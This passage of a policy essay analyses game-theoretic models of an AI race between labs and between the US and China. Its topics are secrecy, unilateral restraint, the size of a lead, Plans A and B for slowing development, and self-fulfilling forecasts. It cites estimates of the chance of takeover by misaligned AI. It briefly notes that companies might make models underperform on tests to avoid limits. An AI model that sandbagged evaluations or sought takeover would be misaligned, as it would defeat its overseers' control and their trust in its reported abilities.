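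Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, showed that this result depends on how much luck there is in the race. In the earlier model, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the weaker side win sometimes and call the strength of the link between score and victory decisiveness, m:

chance that side 1 wins = exp(m × score 1) / [exp(m × score 1) + exp(m × score 2)]

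A side whose score is 0.2 higher wins 55% of the time if decisiveness (m) is 1, 77% if it is 6 and 98% if it is 20. Public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than secrecy when a small advantage nearly guarantees a win, because rivals who learn they are level cut corners. It is safer than secrecy when luck matters more, because rivals who learn they are far apart compete less. In the paper's main illustration, public knowledge becomes the more dangerous of the two once m rises above about 6.

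Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the pattern with two historical cases. Before Sputnik, President Eisenhower had given low priority to the speed of the American satellite programme. The launch made the Soviets' slight lead public, and the United States had its own satellite in orbit within four months. South Africa, by contrast, built its first nuclear weapon in secret in 1979 and five more by 1990 without setting off a race. Both cases fit the theory, but the researchers chose them as illustrations, and South Africa had no neighbour close to building a bomb.

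Decisiveness in AI is hard to judge. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a technology is a new version of an existing one and researchers know how to make progress. If AI companies can get ahead mainly by adding compute to known methods, publishing exactly who is ahead could be the more dangerous choice.

The two lines of work reach different conclusions about openness partly because the players use information differently. In the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu, each side chooses once and uses information to judge whether cutting corners could win the race. In Fudenberg and Koh's, firms keep choosing and use information to check whether a rival has exceeded the pace. If an inspector confirmed that nobody had exceeded an agreed speed, without publishing each company's position, companies would learn that their rivals had kept to the pace but less about whether cutting corners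 could win. Separating the two kinds of information may be hard in practice, since a company that knows its rival's starting point and past speed can work out where the rival is now.

### How far one company's restraint spreads

Two other models from 2026 cover races with more than two competitors. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. If more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed and the risk rises. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them, because each would suffer from a rival's disaster anyway. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a firm in this model that credibly commits to caution should cause its rivals to slow down too.

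Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that racing labs slow down little in response to the danger they create. The paper models three labs that each choose what share of their compute to use for capability research while AI advances from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Each lab bears only part of the danger its speed creates, and arriving early improves its odds of a commercial prize. When the labs race, they use 50% of their compute for research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule that would serve the three labs best, they use 0.06% for research, the period lasts 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 6%.

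The table shows what happens if only one lab holds back. The third column follows from Gan's formula for arrival dates.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | How far behind it finishes | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | Level | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 10 months | 68% |
| 5% | 44% | 14 months | 65% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 49 months | 57% |

A lab that cuts its research to 10% goes from level with the other two to ten months behind and lowers the chance of catastrophe by only 7 percentage points. If all three labs made the same cut, none would fall behind and the chance would drop to 52%.

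Rivals can respond to restraint by speeding up. Gan finds that when one lab slows slightly, its rivals slow too only if the prize is large enough compared with what each lab keeps by avoiding a catastrophe. With two labs, any prize is enough, but the prize must be worth more than three times that amount with three labs and more than eight times with four. Slight restraint may therefore work better between two rivals, such as the United States and China treated as single actors, than among several companies.

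Gan's figures describe a scenario and are not forecasts. The 75% comes from an example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would choose 50%. The labs also choose their research shares only once, so none can later reward a rival's restraint. The prospect of such rewards sustains pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, and its absence helps explain why a lab acting alone achieves so little in Gan's model.

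### Copying, sabotage and unequal speed

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a follower can race at full speed even if the leader has stopped. Real followers learn from leaders, and a follower with less to copy would probably slow down, as in the earlier model of linked speeds. Even a small slowdown would change the result of the worked example, in which the follower races at 1 while the leader advances at 0.5. If having less to copy cut the follower's speed below 0.9, the leader would gain more from slowing down than from racing, even if the follower never chose to hold back. At a follower speed of 0.75, slowing down is worth 0.3574 to the leader and racing is worth 0.3448. If the follower can make nearly all its progress alone, the original result still holds.

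Gan considers an extreme form of spillover where every lab publishes its capability findings at once. No lab can then get ahead, so none has a competitive reason to hurry, and they all slow to the pace set by the common rule. Partial copying may instead speed labs up, since Aghion and colleagues found that a little imitation keeps firms level and trying to get ahead. Gan also warns that in practice labs publish late and keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can read whatever American labs publish.

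Both firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model have the same top speed, so a leader that lets its rival catch up can't regain its lead while the rival races. The United States has far more compute than China and might be able to regain a lost lead. It would then risk less by slowing down to test whether China would reciprocate. American companies are more evenly matched, so the model's assumption fits them better.

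The safety threshold rises at the same rate whatever the firms do. A leader can use its lead to wait for the threshold to rise, but can't make it rise faster by moving researchers or compute to safety. If it could, the safe pace would be faster, and the leader would give up less growth by keeping to it.

None of these models lets one side damage the other's project or cut off its chips. The threat of sabotage could support pacing by deterring a firm from breaking away. But sabotage could also undermine pacing, because a leader able to cripple its rival might stay ahead without offering the rival anything. Export controls could undermine it too, since a follower that expects tighter controls may want to race while it still has chips.

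Finally, both firms in the model agree on how dangerous AI is. With cutoffs of 0.5 and 1, a leader that put the effective hazard at 0.9 would see a chance for both sides to pace, but a follower that put it at 0.4 would prefer to race even if it trusted the leader completely. Having evaluators verify every promise of restraint would not change the follower's mind. The leader would first have to convince it of the danger.

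## Can lead size still guide the choice of strategy?

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the same lead could justify either slowing down or racing, depending on what the rival would do next. But lead size is still useful, because many decisions are too brief or too small to change it much. A planner can treat the lead as fixed when the choice wouldn't change it enough to affect which option is best.

### Decisions that barely move the lead

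Lead size can still guide the choice of strategy when an action is over before the lead can change much. Suppose a company is four months ahead and must decide today whether to shut down a suspicious model for two weeks. Even if all its research stopped and its rival carried on at full speed, it would still be about three and a half months ahead. The main exception is theft, since a rival that copied the model's weights in those two weeks could close the gap at once. The company also can't assume a fixed lead if it plans a two-week shutdown after every new model, because the losses would add up and rivals could prepare for the shutdowns.

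Countries have longer to act on an estimate of their lead, because some causes of a national lead change slowly. *A Networked Leapfrog Strategy to Recapture Technology Leadership* (Mazarr, 2026) warns against "magical thinking" about the structure of the technology balance between the United States and China. Its clearest example is shipbuilding, where China has about 2,000 times the American capacity. An American planner can safely treat that gap as fixed for a decade.

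Chipmaking capacity is nearly as hard to change over two or three years. The Council on Foreign Relations projects that Huawei will produce 2% of Nvidia's computing power in 2027, and doubling that would bring it to only 4%. But the lead, measured in months, can change much faster because it also depends on who may buy the chips, what labs use them for and how easily followers can copy the results. Governments and companies can change all of these within months.

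Small actors can treat the national lead as fixed for longer still. If training one frontier model costs $25 billion, a charity with $10 million to spend on AI safety has 0.04% of that, and its grants won't noticeably change how far the United States is ahead of China. It still needs to forecast the lead, because a four-year research project should suit the lead in 2030 rather than today's. A small AI company can also treat the national lead as fixed, but its own lead over its competitors depends heavily on what it does.

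The reasoning also fails if many small actors follow the same advice. A thousand engineers who join the leading lab because the race looks close might change the lead, even though each one alone makes almost no difference to it.

A map from lead size to strategy can also be useful when dangerous AI arrives, even if it is a poor guide to the years before. For example, the blog post *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarises the advice for Plan C, in which a responsible company is 1 to 12 months ahead. By default, the company pauses once its AI is capable enough to take over both AI research and safety research. It spends most of its lead making that AI trustworthy and keeps the rest for the AI to use afterwards. The company has little time left to enlarge its lead at that point, so it has to plan around the lead it has.

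The company could have enlarged its lead earlier, though, and the roadmap lists buying time as a priority in every phase. Greenblatt's version of the plans assumes a lead of two to nine months for Plan C and one to three years for Plan B, which requires the US government to secure the extra time.

A government or leading lab that is choosing a policy for several years can't rely on any of these defences, because its rivals have time to respond and its choices are big enough to be worth responding to. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* sorts possible futures partly by whether China races and how hard it is to catch up. It acknowledges that policymakers' decisions can shape which future emerges, "at least on the margins". Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028 suggest that the American government's decisions may change the lead by more than the size of the lead itself.

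### One map in two forms

Take again a leader that is 8 points, or four months, ahead on a capability index while both sides gain 2 points a month. The leader expects dangerous systems in nine months, and its strategy map scores each strategy by the lead, L, in months:

value of racing = 40 + 2L

value of pacing = 20 + 6L

The numbers are invented. An extra month is worth more to a leader that paces, because it can spend the month on safety. The two values are equal at five months, so the map returns the usual advice:

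| Lead | Value of racing | Value of pacing | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46 | 38 | Race |
| 4 months | 48 | 44 | Race |
| 6 months | 52 | 56 | Pace |

Suppose a leader with a four-month lead follows the map and races, and both it and the follower speed up by a third. The gap is still 8 points, but the follower could now cover it in three months. When the leader next consults the map, it finds a smaller lead and races again. Each new measurement seems to confirm the advice to race, although racing is what reduced the lead.

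To use lead size to choose a strategy, the leader has to work out what lead each strategy would leave after nine months. If both sides slow down by a third, the 8-point gap amounts to a six-month lead. If only the leader slows down, its lead shrinks by two thirds of a point each month, or 6 points in all, and it ends up one month ahead. The last two columns of the table assume better security, which makes the follower a quarter slower in every case because it has less to copy.

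| What happens | Lead after nine months | Value | Lead with better security | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 3 months | 46 | 7 months | 54 |
| Both slow down | 6 months | 56 | 11 months | 86 |
| Only the leader slows down | 1 month | 26 | 4.3 months | 46 |

The present lead is only the starting point of the calculation. Pacing is the better choice if the follower is more than 67% likely to slow down too. Better security lowers that threshold to 20%.

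The follower's compute also matters. If the follower had too few chips to speed up when the leader did, racing would leave the leader seven months ahead even without better security. That would be worth 54, and pacing would be the better choice only if the leader were more than 93% sure that the follower would show restraint. A planner therefore learns more from the rival's resolve, each side's compute and the leader's security than from the lead alone.

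The scores also leave out the extra time that a joint slowdown gives everyone, however small the lead. After DeepSeek released R1, LawAI argued that even if the United States had lost its lead, the loss would not justify "racing harder". It thought a lost lead "counsels caution and a collaborative approach", which is the opposite of the unrepaired map's result for a small lead.

### Plans A and B as a rule

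A leader can adopt a rule that adjusts its speed to the lead it observes, rather than choosing one speed for the whole period. The AI Futures Project's Plans A and B together form such a rule.

In the scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, Plan A's verified deal with China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Thomas Larsen, the scenario's lead author, as wanting development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* calls joint regulation with China the "linchpin". In the scenario, American officials keep hearing that China would carry on if the United States slowed down alone.

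Plan B is Lifland's fallback if the talks fail and China seems determined to race. The United States would go as slowly as it could without losing, and would also try to slow China down.

A failed negotiation could mislead a leader that followed this rule. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo explains that the talks fail in the project's short scenarios for the other plans because the United States refuses to let China verify American compliance, which China finds unacceptable. An American president might then conclude that China was determined to race, even though better terms could have produced a deal.

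Lifland has compared the plans in something like the repaired form, estimating separately how much time each would provide. According to Timewell, Lifland expects the time between AI that automates coding and AI capable of taking over to be about six years under Plan A, two to three years under Plan B, and about one year if companies keep racing. He puts the chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI at 72% under Plan A, 50% under Plan B and 25% in a race. He is "very much not confident" in the exact figures, but is confident that Plan A is much better than the other two.

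#### What the rule has to observe

Under Plan B, the United States would have to know when to speed up again. If it waits too long, China overtakes it while it is still reacting. The smallest measured lead at which it can safely wait no longer is:

measurement error + monthly loss of lead × (months to notice + months to restart)

Suppose the measured lead could be one month too high, news about the follower is two months old, and restarting research takes a month. If the follower keeps its pace, a leader that has stopped completely loses a month of its lead every month, so it has to restart when the measured lead is four months. A leader with a measured lead of only four months therefore can't stop at all. At half speed, it loses half a month of lead each month and can wait until the measured lead is 2.5 months before returning to full speed, which leaves 1.5 months of lead to use for safety.

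Better information would therefore let the leader go more slowly. The AI Futures Project wants auditors to test American companies' internal models, partly with private questions. Under Plan B, the United States would have no such auditors in Chinese labs, so it would have to rely on intelligence, released models and estimates of chip supplies. Plan A would supply much of the missing information. In the scenario, inspections make each side confident within a year that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of its AI compute.

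The roadmap describes a related rule, "China match", for a situation in which American security is poor and China progresses mainly through leaked models and methods. American companies would go only as fast as China would go by default, and they would give up almost nothing by slowing down early. But while American companies are still racing, nobody can observe how fast China would go without American help. The earlier model's estimates of that speed ranged from less than a tenth of China's present speed to nearly all of it.

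#### How a rival could exploit it

A follower that knew the rule could pretend to be weaker than it was. If Chinese companies kept each new model private for three months and American companies released theirs immediately, a true lead of one month would look like four months. The follower could also drag out the talks while the leader was paused. In the earlier model of linked speeds, three months of talks would reduce a six-month lead to 3.4 months, leaving less of the lead for Plan B if the talks failed. The follower could instead let its models stay well behind while it built data centres for a later sprint. A deadline for the talks would limit the stalling, and counting the follower's chips as well as testing its models would give some warning of the sprint.

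American companies could exploit the rule too. If the government let them go faster whenever China seemed close, they would gain by exaggerating Chinese progress, much as the air force and its suppliers gained from the missile gap. The AI Futures Project also warns that companies might make their models do badly on tests to avoid tighter limits, though it thinks auditors could probably catch them.

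The rule of going "as slowly as possible without losing" can also fail without anyone cheating, because each side decides for itself what counts as losing. Suppose the United States insists on being at least four months ahead. If China can accept being six months behind, a lead of five months satisfies both, and both can slow down. But if China insists on being no more than two months behind, the two demands are incompatible, and each side keeps speeding up to restore its margin until both are going at full speed.

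A leader that ties its speed to the follower's also lets the follower influence how much risk the leader accepts. The AI Futures Project suggests limiting the risk that each company may run, with the government able to relax the limit if China accelerated. In its example, a limit averaging about 1% a month for each of three companies lowers the chance of an AI takeover from 75% to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead. Reducing the chance further would probably require China's cooperation or a longer lead.

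### Forecasts that change what they predict

To choose a speed, a leader needs a forecast of the future lead, and rivals who learn of the forecast may react to it. The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that this kind of reaction made accurate economic forecasts impossible. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives everyday examples of how a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. A forecast can be self-fulfilling, as when a website predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. It can also be self-defeating, as when a traffic service predicts that a road will be quiet and attracts drivers who make it busy.

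Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, showed that a published forecast can come true even when people react to it. In the same year, Herbert Simon showed this for election forecasts, even if some voters switch to the predicted winner and others to the underdog. If F is the published forecast and R(F) is the outcome once everyone has reacted to it, the forecast is correct when R(F) = F. At least one correct forecast exists if the outcome stays within fixed limits and R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

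For example, suppose the lead can be anything from 0 to 12 months, and a forecast of a large lead frightens the follower into spending more:

actual lead = 9 − F/2

A forecast of 10 months produces a lead of 4 months, and a forecast of 2 produces a lead of 8. A forecast of 6 produces a lead of 6, so it comes true even though the follower reacts to it. The general proof is similar. The lowest possible forecast can't overestimate the lead and the highest can't underestimate it, so if the lead changes without jumps as the forecast changes, some forecast in that range must be exactly right.

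In this example, a forecaster could find the correct number by trial and error. After publishing a forecast of 10 months and observing a lead of 4, the forecaster publishes 4 and observes 7, then publishes 7 and observes 5.5. The error halves each time. If the follower reacted so strongly that each extra month in the forecast cut the lead by more than a month, the errors would grow instead.

A correct forecast of the lead may not exist if the follower's reaction is all or nothing. Suppose China starts a crash programme if the forecast is above six months, and the lead ends up at three months. Otherwise China does nothing, and the lead ends up at nine. Any forecast up to six months is then too low, and any forecast above six is too high.

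Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that forecasters can deal with such jumps by partly randomising their forecasts. In the crash-programme example, they could forecast six months half the time and slightly more than six months the other half. Both the forecasts and the outcomes would average about six months, but each forecast would be wrong by about three months. Perdomo shows that forecasts can pass demanding tests of accuracy and still be this unhelpful. The method also relies on repeated trials, and a race to superintelligence might happen only once.

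Even if a correct forecast exists, the forecaster may never find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know how people will react to the forecast, including how far they will believe it. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct forecast may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data. Reflexivity therefore doesn't make forecasting an AI lead impossible, but the forecaster has to study how the rival will react as well as its AI models.

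A correct forecast can also do harm. Palacio-Vera describes "trackers", people who do whatever they expect others to do, as depositors do in a bank run. If everyone is a tracker and believes the forecast, it comes true. Governments in a trust dilemma behave similarly, since each races if it expects the other to. The American story of an AI race with China may misrepresent Chinese priorities, according to Transformer, but it could come true in this way.

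### Advice that survives being followed

Advice about strategy can also be self-fulfilling. In the worked map, racing leaves a three-month lead, and the map's recommendation for that lead is to race. If both sides slow down, the lead is six months, and the recommendation is to pace. Following either recommendation preserves the lead that justified it, but joint pacing is worth 56 and racing 46.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call a prediction rule stable if it still looks best on the data that people collect after adopting it. They call it optimal if no other rule would do better after people react to whichever rule is adopted. They compare stable rules to echo chambers, because the evidence people see never gives them a reason to change their choice. A leader that always races is in a similar position, since it never sees how its rival would respond to restraint. A trial slowdown could provide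 some evidence, though the rival might respond differently to a lasting policy.

It is still worth checking whether advice would remain sound once people followed it, because this can expose a plan that undermines itself. A long slowdown under Plan A could undermine itself by letting unused compute pile up. Kokotajlo warns that if the deal collapsed, countries might have 10 or even 100 times as much compute as when they signed it, and the new race would be even faster than the one they had stopped.

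*AI 2040* tries to solve this by making the build-up reversible. The United States would put its new data centres in Mongolia and China would put its own in Canada, where each could destroy the other's if the deal broke down. Destroying them would return both sides to roughly the compute they had at the start, but would not restore the American lead, because Plan A deliberately lets dozens of companies reach the frontier. If the deal failed after several years, the United States might have to fall back on Plan B with no lead left.
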